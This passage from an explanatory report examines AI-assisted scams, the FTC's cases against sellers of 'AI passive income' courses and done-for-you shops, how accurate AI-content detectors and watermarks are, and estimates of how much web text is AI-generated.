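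AI companies can see some of what these groups do. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams, and to impersonate police. OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp. Its *Scam operations* (2025) covers similar networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used AI to write scripts, translate messages and pose as other people. These groups run a different business from the forum member selling an e-book, and can take far more from each victim.

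OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) supports the forum study on one important point. In the cases it describes, the groups OpenAI banned had repeatedly added AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion because it doesn't want to be known for making new crimes possible, but Hughes and colleagues have no such interest and reached much the same view from different data.

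An AI company sees the messages a scammer sends to its model, but it may not see whether a victim paid, and it can't follow anyone who switches to a competitor's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders sometimes use several models at different stages. OpenAI's reports also cover only cases that the company caught and chose to publish. An edition from June 2025 contained ten, including a comment-spam operation that apparently came from the Philippines. Such cases show that the abuse exists, but not how many scammers use ChatGPT or how many OpenAI misses.

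Anthropic's reports have similar limits. In November 2025 the company described a spying campaign in which hackers had used its coding assistant to run ordinary hacking tools on a larger scale. Hughes and colleagues cite a rebuttal suggesting that these attempts often failed. By publishing such a case, a company shows that it watches for abuse, but it also advertises its model's abilities. Because the case concerned espionage, it has little bearing on people who farm royalties or sell fake girlfriends.

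Police forces and agencies such as Europol can question suspects and examine seized computers, which forum researchers and AI companies cannot do. Hughes and colleagues note that police report the use of AI in fraud and scams. But police learn mainly about crimes that somebody reports and an officer has time to investigate. A fan who loses $150 may never complain, and a site full of worthless articles usually breaks no law. Police agencies also compete for public money, which gives them a reason to emphasise new threats.

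"Don't panic" is therefore sensible advice about small-time hackers, at least for the period it covers. It is much weaker as advice about organised fraud, because the evidence behind it doesn't come from organised fraudsters. The researchers saw AI used most for spam, so the advice doesn't mean that AI spam is harmless or rare.

Hughes and colleagues warn that AI's greatest effect on cybercrime may come from layoffs that push skilled programmers into fraud and get-rich-quick schemes. In the saturation example, each operator's costs include the wage they could earn elsewhere. That wage is lower for someone who has lost a good job and can't find another, so a scheme that once wasn't worth their time may seem worthwhile.

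## How are people defrauded by promises of easy AI income?

Some people who hope to get rich with AI lose their savings before they have published anything. They buy a course or a ready-made business that is supposed to earn money with little work. The seller can keep selling it even after so many people have copied the method that it no longer makes money. The best evidence comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has taken action against at least eight such sellers since 2023.

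### From a free video to a $9,800 coach

Two brothers, Christian and Rasmus Mikkelsen, run Publishing.com, which sells training in publishing e-books and audiobooks on Amazon. The FTC's July 2026 *Complaint* against them describes how the company sold its courses. Adverts on Facebook and YouTube offered a free training video in return for an email address. In the video, the brothers described a system that they said had made them rich, but they kept the details for people who bought the course, usually for $1,995. The company's coaches then encouraged students to buy a second programme for $9,800, which included more coaching and software that drafted books with AI.

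Promotional emails promised $1,000 to $3,000 a month for an hour's work a day, or roughly $33 to $100 an hour. In one video, Christian Mikkelsen held up a bank balance receipt with the caption "I don't need the money." Viewers might otherwise wonder why anyone with a reliable way to get rich would spend millions of dollars on adverts to share it.

The expensive second step can add a lot to the seller's income. Suppose 1,000 people buy the course and 100 of them also buy the coaching. The course brings in $1,995,000 and the coaching another $980,000, so a tenth of the customers raise the company's income by almost half. Students who have earned nothing so far may also be easy to persuade, because they may believe coaching is what they were missing.

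The FTC alleged that many students made no profit. Some found they had to pay to produce and advertise their books, and one reported spending more than $49,000 on adverts alone.

The emails also promised a full refund for 12 months, "no questions asked", but the company's terms of service allowed only three days. Between October 2024 and March 2025, the company would consider a later refund only if the student had carried out the method by publishing a book of at least 25,000 words or a two-hour audiobook. It told two customers that they would also owe it 5% of what their books earned, a condition that appeared in neither its adverts nor its terms.

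### Businesses that supposedly run themselves

Other companies sell a "done for you" business. The seller sets up a shop on Amazon or a similar site and promises to run it, while the buyer puts up the money. The FTC says Ascend Ecom charged tens of thousands of dollars for a shop and required buyers to spend tens of thousands more on stock. People will pay far more for one of these businesses than for a course because they see it as an investment.

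Air AI sold both coaching and the right to resell its software, which was supposed to hold phone conversations in place of human sales staff. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), the coaching package cost $15,000 to $30,000 and a resale licence $25,000 to $100,000. Prices seemed to depend on how much each customer could pay. One man could afford only $2,500, so the company persuaded him to put that down as a deposit and borrow another $17,000. Many of the customers wanted to become business coaches themselves.

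Its sales videos claimed that a "very small" client using ten AI telephone agents would earn the licence holder $10,000 a year. At that rate, ten such clients would repay even a $100,000 licence within a year, but only if businesses wanted the product. The FTC alleged that the software often couldn't place calls or record an email address. One licence holder spent months preparing a demonstration for a building company. The AI agent read out parts of the script that weren't meant to be spoken, hung up on people and made up answers, so he decided he couldn't show it to the client.

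### What AI adds

Sellers can make the promise of an income for an hour's work a day believable by saying that AI will do the rest. Adding AI to the pitch can also make an old business look new. Publishing.com launched its course in 2019 as Audio Income Academy and renamed it AI Publishing Academy in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out. Bratislav Rozenfeld sold online shops under the name Passive Scaling until customers demanded refunds and sued. The FTC alleged that in 2023 he rebranded the business as FBA Machine and advertised "AI-powered" tools for pricing goods.

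Some sellers advertise AI that doesn't exist. Click Profit, another seller of online shops, boasted of a $5 million supercomputer whose AI could pick the best goods to sell. Entrepreneur's *‘Passive Income’ Amazon AI ‘Scheme’ Allegedly Scammed Customers* reports that the FTC alleged no such technology existed. Other sellers charge for courses on real AI tools that anybody could use without a course. Automators, which the FTC sued in August 2023, promoted an AI coaching programme that told students to write customer service scripts with ChatGPT, according to JD Supra's *Can’t Lie About Your AI*. The company claimed its students were making more than $10,000 a month "in sales". A shop that sells $10,000 of goods may keep only a few hundred dollars after paying for stock, adverts and Amazon's fees.

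AI can also fabricate evidence of success. In 2024, the FTC alleged that some subscribers to Rytr, an AI writing service, had used its review and testimonial generator to produce tens of thousands of reviews. The commissioners voted 3–2 to bring the case, and Andrew Ferguson, who voted against it, has since become the agency's chairman. Tom's Guide's *If this 22-year-old made $400,000 over the weekend, why can't I?* (July 2026) reports that AI-generated stories about young millionaires are flooding social media. Its first example is a 22-year-old whose invented influencer supposedly earned $6,500 from one sponsored post.

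However, most of the deception documented in the FTC's cases against sellers of courses and shops did not require AI. Publishing.com used real people for its testimonials, some of them employees, and ran a testimonial contest with a $10,000 grand prize. It also offered free coaching in return for five-star reviews. The FTC alleged that Click Profit's co-founder fanned himself with cash in the company's adverts.

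### The FTC's cases

In September 2024 the FTC announced a group of cases called Operation AI Comply. Three concerned online shops: Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine. The agency had already sued FBA Machine that June. The table lists these and four later cases. The sums and earnings are the FTC's allegations.

| Company | Promise | Money taken | What buyers earned | Outcome |
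|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend Ecom | At least $10,000 a month by the second year | At least $25 million | Nearly all missed the promised income | Ban and $25 million judgment, 2025 |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders | $10,000 a month | No total given | Many complained of little or nothing | Ban and $9.8 million judgment, May 2025 |
| FBA Machine | A "7-figure business" with guaranteed income | More than $15.9 million | Promised income rarely, if ever, appeared | Ban and $15.7 million judgment, July 2025 |
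| Click Profit | Hundreds of thousands of dollars or more in guaranteed income | At least $14 million | Over half of its Amazon shops had little or no income | Ban and judgments of $13.6 million and $7.3 million, August 2025 |
| Growth Cave | Significant income from various business opportunities | Nearly $50 million | Results regularly fell short | Ban and $48.6 million judgment, January 2026 |
| Air AI | Double the buyer's money within months | About $19 million | Most missed the promised income | Ban and $18 million judgment, March 2026 |
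| Publishing.com | $1,000 to $3,000 a month | No total given | Many made no profit | $1.5 million payment and no ban, final in July 2026 |

The FTC has given figures on how buyers' businesses performed for only one of these companies, Click Profit. After Amazon's fees, more than a fifth of its Amazon shops earned nothing, and another third had less than $2,500 in gross lifetime sales, according to the FTC. Buyers had paid at least $55,000 each. PPC Land's *FTC settles with e-commerce scheme operators in massive fraud case* gives the figures before fees: about 14% of 230 shops had no sales, and about a third had less than $5,000. Some of the shops may have had low lifetime sales because they were new. But few had much chance to sell more, because Amazon suspended or blocked about 95% of them for breaking its rules, Entrepreneur reports.

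For the other companies, the FTC relied on customer complaints and broad statements such as "most consumers". Its lawyers choose examples that help their case, and people who made money have little reason to complain. The defendants also settled before the allegations could be tested at trial. Ascend's owners settled without admitting liability, according to Midpage's *Federal Trade Commission v. Ascend Capventures Inc* (2025).

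### How much of the money comes back?

The judgments in the table are much larger than the sums that buyers are likely to recover. In each of the six cases that ended in a ban, the defendants couldn't pay in full, so the order suspended part of the judgment. In most of these cases, the full amount falls due if the defendants lied about their finances. Air AI's operators have to pay $50,000 of their $18 million judgment, according to the FTC. In August 2024, one of the owners told customers waiting for refunds that the company was "completely out of cash", but it kept selling licences.

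Other defendants still had assets to give up. The FTC announced that Growth Cave's two chief executives agreed to sell assets including a multimillion-dollar house, a Rolls-Royce and a Ferrari, and that the owner of Ecommerce Empire Builders gave up rental properties and luxury watches. It also reports that the owners of Automators surrendered millions in assets, and that two of them accepted a lifetime ban on selling business opportunities or coaching for online shops.

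The bans may protect future customers better than the payments compensate past ones. They bind the owners as well as their companies, so Rozenfeld can't avoid them by choosing a third name. The FTC also barred him from helping anyone else sell a business opportunity. The FTC says Ascend's owners are also banned from selling business coaching.

Publishing.com received a lighter penalty. The FTC can use the company's $1.5 million for refunds, according to the agency's *In the Matter of Publishing.com* (2026). That would repay the basic course fee for about 750 people, but the company had thousands of customers. The FTC says the company may keep selling courses, and may advertise earnings if the claims aren't misleading and it has a reasonable basis for them. Each violation of the final order could cost it up to $53,088.

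### When is an earnings claim illegal?

American law generally treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who are acting reasonably and if it matters to their decision. Faye and Zhang of the consultancy Analysis Group set out this test in *FTC Financial Deception Enforcement and Rulemaking Post-AMG Capital* (2026), and they find that the FTC applies it to AI as it does to anything else. The claim can be implied, for example by a man showing his bank balance, and the seller needs evidence for it. In the Publishing.com case, the FTC alleged that the earnings claims were either false or unsubstantiated, either of which would be enough to make them deceptive.

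An earnings claim can be true and still mislead. Publishing.com's emails said that more than 200 students had quit their jobs. If that was accurate and the company had, say, 5,000 customers, about 4% of them had succeeded, but somebody who watches one success story after another will probably expect better odds. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit advises in *FTC's Case Against Air AI Highlights Ongoing Enforcement Trend* that earnings claims should reflect typical results rather than the best cases.

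This test applies to the advertising, so a course can lawfully teach a method that hardly ever works. A seller may charge $1,995 for lessons in making AI-written e-books if the adverts describe the lessons accurately and don't mislead anyone about what students earn. Sellers have a strong reason to leave out a failure rate such as 96%, because few people would buy a course that advertised it.

The FTC's powers to recover money are weaker than its powers to stop a deceptive advert. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the law the agency had used to get court orders didn't let it reclaim customers' money. The agency now usually needs a more specific law or rule to recover money. It used the Telemarketing Sales Rule and the Business Opportunity Rule against Air AI. The Business Opportunity Rule requires sellers to give buyers certain documents, including information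 about any earnings claims. In January 2025 the FTC proposed extending this rule to some kinds of business coaching. The proposal was still pending in mid-2026, according to Faye and Zhang.

### "It depends how hard you work"

Sellers can argue that customers' results depend on effort, and they partly do, since a student who never publishes a book won't sell any. But a company that advertises an hour's work a day can't reasonably blame customers for working only that long. Blaming them is even less reasonable for a "done for you" shop, where the buyer has paid the seller to do the work. Some customers also failed despite trying. In complaints that the FTC quotes, one Publishing.com student described studying every day for months, and another had written a book and still lost money.

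Sellers can account for effort by calculating the success rate only among customers who finished the course. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 imaginary customers finished, and all 200 successes were among them. The success rate rises from 4% to 20%, but four out of five people who did everything they were told still failed. A seller who has collected these figures could publish both rates.

The FTC requires sellers to have evidence for an income claim before they make it, so they can't promise an income and then blame customers who don't earn it. Courts haven't decided how far sellers can defend themselves by saying customers didn't put in enough effort, because all eight companies settled. Judges did temporarily halt several of the businesses while the cases were under way.

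### How much do people lose?

Americans reported losing $750.6 million to business and job opportunity scams in 2024, according to the FTC. Job and employment agency scams made up $501 million of this, up from $90 million in 2020. The other $250 million or so was lost to the rest of the category, which includes business packages like Ascend's.

Many victims never report a loss. PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* cites an FTC estimate that fraud of all kinds may have cost Americans up to $195.9 billion in 2024, about 16 times the $12 billion they reported. The gap for courses could be larger or smaller. People who blame their failure on a lack of effort may not see themselves as victims.

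The FTC can pursue only a few sellers. It says it received 3 million fraud reports in 2025 and brought 40 actions over fraud and other consumer problems in fiscal year 2025. An influencer who takes in $14,700 by selling a $49 course to 300 people is unlikely to be a target. People reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams of every kind that began on social media, where many of these courses are advertised. That was eight times the 2020 figure, according to the FTC.

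None of these figures measures how much of the loss is due to AI. The FTC gave totals for five of the companies in the table, which together took roughly $120 million over several years, but some of their customers would probably have bought a shop without the talk of AI. In March 2023, Publishing.com's course taught people to sell audiobooks, and in May it taught them to do much the same with AI. American cases also don't measure how much people lose in other countries, where they can watch the same adverts on YouTube.

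Some larger frauds have not used AI as their main attraction. The FTC and the state of Nevada sued IM Mastery Academy in 2025 over promises of high earnings from financial training and from recruiting other members. Proposed settlements with individual defendants in that case total more than $900 million, according to Faye and Zhang.

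## Can AI spam be detected?

AI detectors, which estimate whether AI made something, work well on a few hundred words of ordinary English but are less reliable on short texts, other languages, pictures and songs. Even a correct result shows only how an item was made, not whether it is spam or part of a fraud.

### AI-made or spam?

All four combinations exist:

| | Spam or fraud | Neither |
|---|---|---|
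| AI-made | AutoBait's slideshows | A help page that AI drafted and an engineer checked |
| Made by people | Genuine photographs that an eWhoring seller passes off as their own | A reporter's own account of a council meeting |

A platform that deleted everything made with AI would lose the help page and keep the stolen photographs.

Legitimate publishers also use AI, so detecting AI text isn't enough to identify spam. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) examined 186,000 articles and detected AI use in roughly 9% of them, mostly at small local outlets, according to Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. A local paper that uses AI to tidy up its articles isn't a content farm, though perhaps it should tell its readers.

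### How text detectors work

Some detectors are classifiers trained on texts labelled as human or AI. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how their company trained one. They collected about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT. For some of these, they had language models write a counterpart, for instance by generating a title for a human essay and then a new essay with that title. Since both texts cover the same subject, the classifier has to learn differences in the writing.

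Most of these pairs were easy to classify, and adding more of them stopped helping. So Emi and Spero ran the classifier over the remaining human documents, found the ones it wrongly labelled as AI, generated counterparts for them and trained it again. This focuses the training on human writing that resembles AI writing.

A classifier works best on the kinds of text it was trained on. When Emi and Spero trained their classifier without any emails, it wrongly flagged 0.8% of emails from the energy company Enron as AI-generated. After they trained it on most of those emails, it made no errors on 1,000 they had held back.

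*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) presents Binoculars, a detector that needs no labelled examples. It relies on the probability that a language model gives each possible next word. AI text tends to consist of words that other language models also give a high probability, while people's word choices are less predictable. "Perplexity" measures how unlikely a text's words are, on average, according to a model, so low perplexity suggests that AI wrote the text.

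An odd request can defeat this simple test. Hans and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer had high perplexity, because a model that hasn't seen the request gives "capybara" and "astrophysicist" little chance of appearing together. Binoculars corrects for this by using two similar models:

score = log-perplexity of the text ÷ log cross-perplexity of the two models

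The top half measures how unlikely the actual words are. The bottom half measures how unlikely one model's predictions are according to the other model, at each point in the same text. A strange subject raises both halves, so its effect largely cancels out. If the top is 2.2 and the bottom is 3.0, the score is 0.73, which is below the cut-off of about 0.9, so Binoculars flags the text as AI. If a person wrote about the same capybara and the top came to 3.1 instead, the score would be 1.03 and Binoculars would not flag it.

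### How accurate are they?

Commercial detectors now do very well on plain English prose. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tested three of them on passages of about 500 words each. Of these, 495 were written before ChatGPT by 99 established writers, and the rest were generated by three recent AI models.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain AI passages missed | AI passages in an author's style missed |
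|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% |

The last column covers passages in which the AI imitated a particular writer. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, and each detector missed about a quarter of the imitations.

A larger test a year earlier gave similar results for ordinary AI text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on 1,992 human passages and on AI versions of them by each of four models. Pangram wrongly flagged less than 1% of human passages in every genre and missed at most 2% of AI ones. An older open-source detector wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on the genre. These figures somewhat overstate every detector's accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas tuned each one's cut-off on the same passages they used to test it.

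The choice of product matters. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that other detectors in the same test failed on every text. Small tests can make a good detector look perfect. Allaham and Diakopoulos found that Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human and 200 AI texts, but a detector with a true error rate of 1.5% would make no errors on 200 texts about one time in 20.

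Short texts contain less evidence of AI writing, and fake reviews are often under 50 words. Among AI-written restaurant reviews of that length, GPTZero missed 7% to 20%, depending on which model wrote them, while Pangram missed at most 7%. These rates are rough because there were only about 30 such reviews per model.

Detectors can make more mistakes on real web pages than on test passages. Visokay and colleagues ran detectors on pages from before 2022, so almost any page flagged as AI-written had to be a mistake. They had set a free, open version of Pangram to wrongly flag 1% of human test passages, but it flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The mistakes clustered on particular sites, so page templates probably triggered them. The commercial version, Pangram 4, flagged only two of 20,100 old pages. Pangram gave the team free use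 of its detector but had no say in the research.

### Other languages and mixed authorship

Detectors are much less accurate in many languages other than English. In a test on non-English texts, Pangram 4 caught 71% of those written by older AI models, the open version caught 36% and Binoculars caught 15%.

Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, tested five free detectors on Kazakh, a language none of them was trained for. One flagged 81% of human passages as AI, and another flagged 80% of published student reports and essays. A third flagged nothing, human or AI. When Ozaman reset the cut-offs to allow about 1% false alarms, none of the five caught more than 1.3% of the AI text. Ozaman then built a detector for Kazakh that flagged 0.9% of human passages. It caught 85% of AI text from models used in its training, but only 61% from two models made in Kazakhstan.

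Detectors differ most on text that is partly human and partly AI, which is common. On 258 English texts that people wrote with AI, the open version of Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars 34%. Which result is better depends on how much AI help makes a text "AI-made". *DetectRL-X* (2026), a test of detectors in several languages, found that the best one scored about 97% at separating human from AI text, but 76% when mixed text was added as a third category.

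Detectors can flag text that AI has only lightly edited. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of research abstracts that AI had only polished, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. The detectors also disagreed in the newspaper study, where GPTZero labelled as human 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI.

Some detectors report a percentage, which readers easily mistake for the share of the text that AI wrote. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) warns against this reading. It also notes that, according to Pangram's own documentation, the detector can't reliably judge AI translations.

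People can also disguise AI text, often with software that rewrites it. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught nearly all longer passages after such rewriting, while GPTZero missed about half. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, more than 96% of disguised texts escaped detection. The two studies used different material. Detectors and rewriting tools also change quickly, so neither result is likely to hold for long. Many search spammers may not bother with disguise, since Google doesn't forbid AI text.

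### How many flags are wrong?

A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI-made items it catches, and its specificity is the share of human-made items it correctly clears. The chance that a flagged item is AI-made depends on both figures and on how common AI-made items are.

Suppose a website has 1,000 pages, 100 of them AI-made, and checks them with a detector that has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The detector flags 90 of the 100 AI pages. It also flags 5% of the 900 human pages, which is 45, so a third of its 135 flags are wrong.

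| AI-made pages per 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 85% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 5% |

A better detector, with one false alarm per 1,000 human pages, would wrongly flag about one page on the site with 100 AI pages, instead of 45. With a poor detector, nearly every flag can be wrong. Ozaman calculated that if 5% of Kazakh texts were AI-written, 93% of one free detector's flags would fall on honest writers. Wrong flags also distort estimates of how much AI text there is.

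The website's owner may want to remove spam rather than AI text. Suppose 30 of the 100 AI pages are spam and none of the human pages are. The detector flags 27 of the 30, but if the owner deleted all 135 flagged pages, four out of five of the deleted pages would not be spam.

An accusation can do serious harm even when the detector is usually right. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing began reviewing its winning story after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of the text as AI-generated. The story's author denies using AI, and the prize had reached no conclusion when Visokay and colleagues described the case.

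### Watermarks and provenance labels

An AI company can also mark the text its models produce. One kind of watermark randomly splits the vocabulary in two before each word and makes the model slightly favour one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone who knows the secret rule can count the favoured words. In 200 words of human text, about 100 would be favoured, give or take about seven. A text of that length with 130 favoured words almost certainly carries the watermark, because fewer than one in 50,000 human texts would contain that many by chance.

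A watermark is therefore strong evidence that content is AI-generated, but its absence means little. Hans and colleagues point out that watermarking requires full control over the model, and people who run an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. Many small operators use mainstream chatbots, though, so watermarking the output of those chatbots would cover a good deal of AI spam, provided the AI companies let platforms check for the watermark.

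A provenance label attached to a file records which camera or program made it and how people have edited it since. A digital signature can reveal whether someone has tampered with the label. But the label may disappear when a website converts the file, so a missing label proves nothing until most genuine pictures carry one. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act calls for machine-readable marking of AI output, and *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026) cites a study for the European Commission on how to do this for audio.

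Visible labels such as Fanvue's are simpler, but they rely on sellers to be honest and on fans to read them. An accurately labeled AI picture can still be spam, and a digitally signed photograph from a camera can be stolen.

### Songs, pictures, video and voices

Deezer's researchers published an early detector for AI music (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, 2025). Many music generators first produce a compressed version of a song, then use a decoder to turn it into sound, which leaves faint traces in the audio. The researchers compressed 25,000 real tracks and rebuilt each one with four decoding systems in nine settings. The copies had the same music as the originals, so the detector couldn't succeed by learning, say, that AI makes more pop than classical music. It was right 99.8% of the time on snippets less than a second long.

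Afchar and colleagues then looked for the detector's weaknesses. After some ordinary changes to the audio, it labelled nearly all the copies from several decoders as real, while its accuracy on real songs barely changed. A version trained on one family of decoders usually missed the others completely. The detector seems to recognise particular traces and classify everything else as real, so it could miss most songs from a new generator. Further training restored its accuracy, and they conclude that such detectors need regular updates, like antivirus software. These tests don't show how well Deezer's current detector handles new generators.

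Detectors of AI-generated images can also be unreliable. *TextFake* (2026) tested three of them on pictures containing writing, as posters and adverts often do, in 28 languages. Their average accuracy was 86% for Burmese but only 57.5% for English, not much better than guessing, which could make English-language adverts hard to screen. The study suggests that image generators render English with few visible flaws because they were trained on so much of it.

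Detectors for fake videos and voices are likely to have similar trouble with unfamiliar generators. Afchar and colleagues note that earlier research had already found forgery detectors unreliable on material unlike their training data.

### How well do people do?

Some people are very good at spotting AI text. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer paid readers to judge 300 English articles, half of them AI-written. Five readers often used chatbots for writing, and their majority vote was wrong on only one article. Four others, who didn't use chatbots for writing, judged a first batch of 60. They caught 57% of the AI articles but also mislabeled 52% of the human ones as AI. That is close to guessing, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5.

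The experienced readers noticed words that AI overuses, such as "crucial" and "testament", as well as formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. The others tended to suspect any unusual word or neutral tone. Five experts are a small group, and they weren't equally reliable. One caught at least 87% of the articles by earlier models but only 17% of those by the newer o1-pro, though this reader's mistakes didn't show up in the majority vote.

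Human checking also costs far more than generating spam. The readers earned about $2 per article, so having five of them check each of the imaginary houseplant site's 10,000 pages would cost $100,000. The pages cost $200 to generate, and Pangram would check them for about $230 at the average price per passage in Jabarian and Imas' test.

People do much worse with faces, videos and voices. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises a large study in which people could not tell AI faces from photographs and trusted the AI faces more. Training barely helped. But *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) cites a later experiment in which three kinds of training all improved accuracy, so people may be able to learn a particular generator's flaws.

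For *DF26* (2026), a new collection of fake videos, people watched five-second clips without sound. They correctly identified 76% of the real videos but only 53% of the fakes. In two similar collections, people identified 70% to 75% of the fakes. Longer clips with sound might be easier to judge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI material combining video, audio and text seems easier to detect than text or audio alone. It also cites a study in which people mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time.

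In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners heard scam messages recorded by people or generated by AI. They correctly told which were which 37.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. A group with some education about phishing still got an average of 9.6 of 16 recordings wrong. Many listeners relied on emotion and manner of speaking, which AI voices increasingly reproduce.

*How Much AI Is in This Track?* cites a 2025 survey by Deezer and the polling company Ipsos as showing that 97% of people can't tell AI songs from human ones. Such figures depend on how many songs a person has to get right. Someone who guesses randomly on three songs will get at least one wrong 87.5% of the time.

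People may detect AI spam better when they can use information beyond the item itself, as viewers did when they exposed the fake model "Elizabeth Reid" by recognising a house in the background.

### Signals from behaviour

Platforms can look for spam and fraud by examining how an operator publishes content, promotes it and collects the money, without judging the content itself.

| What to examine | Suspicious pattern | Possible innocent explanation |
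|---|---|---|
| Publishing speed | One person publishes thousands of articles a day | A news agency supplies many outlets |
| Accounts and payments | Hundreds of accounts share a device or bank card | An agency manages accounts for its clients |
| Links | Many unrelated sites link to the same few businesses | The businesses sponsor local clubs |
| Listening | An account starts a new song every two minutes, day and night | A café leaves its music on |

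A sudden change of identity is another clue, as with the road-safety website that became a betting page or the rock show's Facebook page that began posting AI images.

Michael Smith's fraud shows why these signals can work better than a detector. A distributor spotted signs of fake streaming while his music was still human-made, when even a perfect AI detector would have flagged none of it. A detector could have identified his later songs as AI-made, but not shown that bots were playing them.

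Investigators have uncovered other schemes by finding connections between accounts or sites, as Tang and colleagues did with the GEO network in China and Manach did with French news sites. An AI detector could have flagged many of the same articles, but it couldn't have shown that one operator was behind them.

Behaviour is also more expensive to disguise. An operator can change the style of 10,000 articles for almost nothing by switching to a new AI model, but looking like 1,000 different people requires accounts, devices and payment methods. Smith could hide his bots by spreading their plays over more songs and accounts, but he had to pay for both.

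These signals also have weaknesses. Logins and payment details are private, so outsiders can rarely check a platform's decision. Someone who sells one worthless AI e-book a month behaves much like any other author. A fake creator may use a different company's service for each step, so no single company sees the whole fraud. Detection also achieves little unless somebody acts on it. Smith, for example, kept earning for years after the first warning.

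Behavioural signals and detectors can work well together. If a platform first picks out sites that publish implausibly fast, AI pages will be much more common on those sites than on the web as a whole. If half of the sites' pages are AI-made, about 5% of the flags from the detector in the earlier example will be wrong, instead of a third. Reviewers can then read a sample of the flagged pages to judge whether they are useful to readers. They should also check some of the unflagged pages, because these will include spam written by people.

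## How much AI spam is there?

Nobody has measured how much of the web is AI spam, only how much of it is AI-made text, and a lot of that text isn't spam.

A count of AI text sets only a rough upper limit on AI-written spam. Suppose a quarter of web pages contain AI text. AI spam would then make up 1.25% of all pages if one in 20 of the pages with AI text is spam, and 12.5% if half are.

### Correcting a detector's count

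Even AI text is hard to count, because detectors make mistakes. In the earlier example, a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% flagged 13.5% of a website's pages, although only 10% were AI-made. Anyone who knows the detector's error rates can work backwards from the flags:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.085 ÷ 0.85, which gives 10%.

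The formula works because this detector would flag 5% of pages if none were AI-made and 90% if all were. The observed 13.5% is 8.5 points above the bottom of that 85-point range, so a tenth of the pages must be AI-made.

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, and its accuracy depends on the error rates used. The same flags would imply a true share of 4.4% if the detector's specificity were 90%, and 14% if it were 99%.

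### One web page in four

The most careful count comes from Visokay and colleagues, who published it in October 2026. They took 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies much of the public web. The snapshots run from January 2019 to August 2026. The team kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 80 English words.

The researchers ran the open version of Pangram on every page and Binoculars on the pages with English text. They estimated the detectors' false-alarm rates from the 30 snapshots made before 2022, and their miss rates from collections of text known to be AI-generated. The open version of Pangram detected 72% of the fully AI-generated English texts in one collection, about twice its rate for non-English texts.

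Open Pangram's false-alarm rate was 4.5% for English pages but 28.5% for mixed-language ones, and this difference greatly affects the estimates. Suppose it flags 40% of the pages of each kind and catches 72% of the AI-made ones. By the formula, 53% of the English pages are AI-made but only 26% of the mixed-language ones. The team's statistical model made similar corrections for different kinds of page, then weighted the results to match the whole archive.

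About 24% of pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, according to the model's estimate. That share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% for pages on .com domains and about 6% for those on .gov and .edu.

### How firm is the 24%?

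The model's range of 22.9% to 24.4% understates the uncertainty. A detector may flag more pages because there is more AI text, or because it is making more mistakes on human text, for instance if people have begun to write like chatbots. The team measured false alarms on old pages, but nobody can do the same for recent pages because nobody knows which of those people wrote.

Visokay and colleagues assumed that the detectors' accuracy changed once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. Fourteen variations on the model that kept this assumption gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. When the team let accuracy change gradually in a small pilot, the estimate for the end of the period fell to between 9% and 22%, and the share of AI text seemed to decline late in the series. Both versions fitted the pilot data about equally well, so the 24% estimate and the faster growth depend partly on an assumption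 that the team couldn't test.

In the most recent snapshots, the second detector, Binoculars, flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Pangram flagged. The researchers call it close to uninformative, so the result depends mainly on Pangram.

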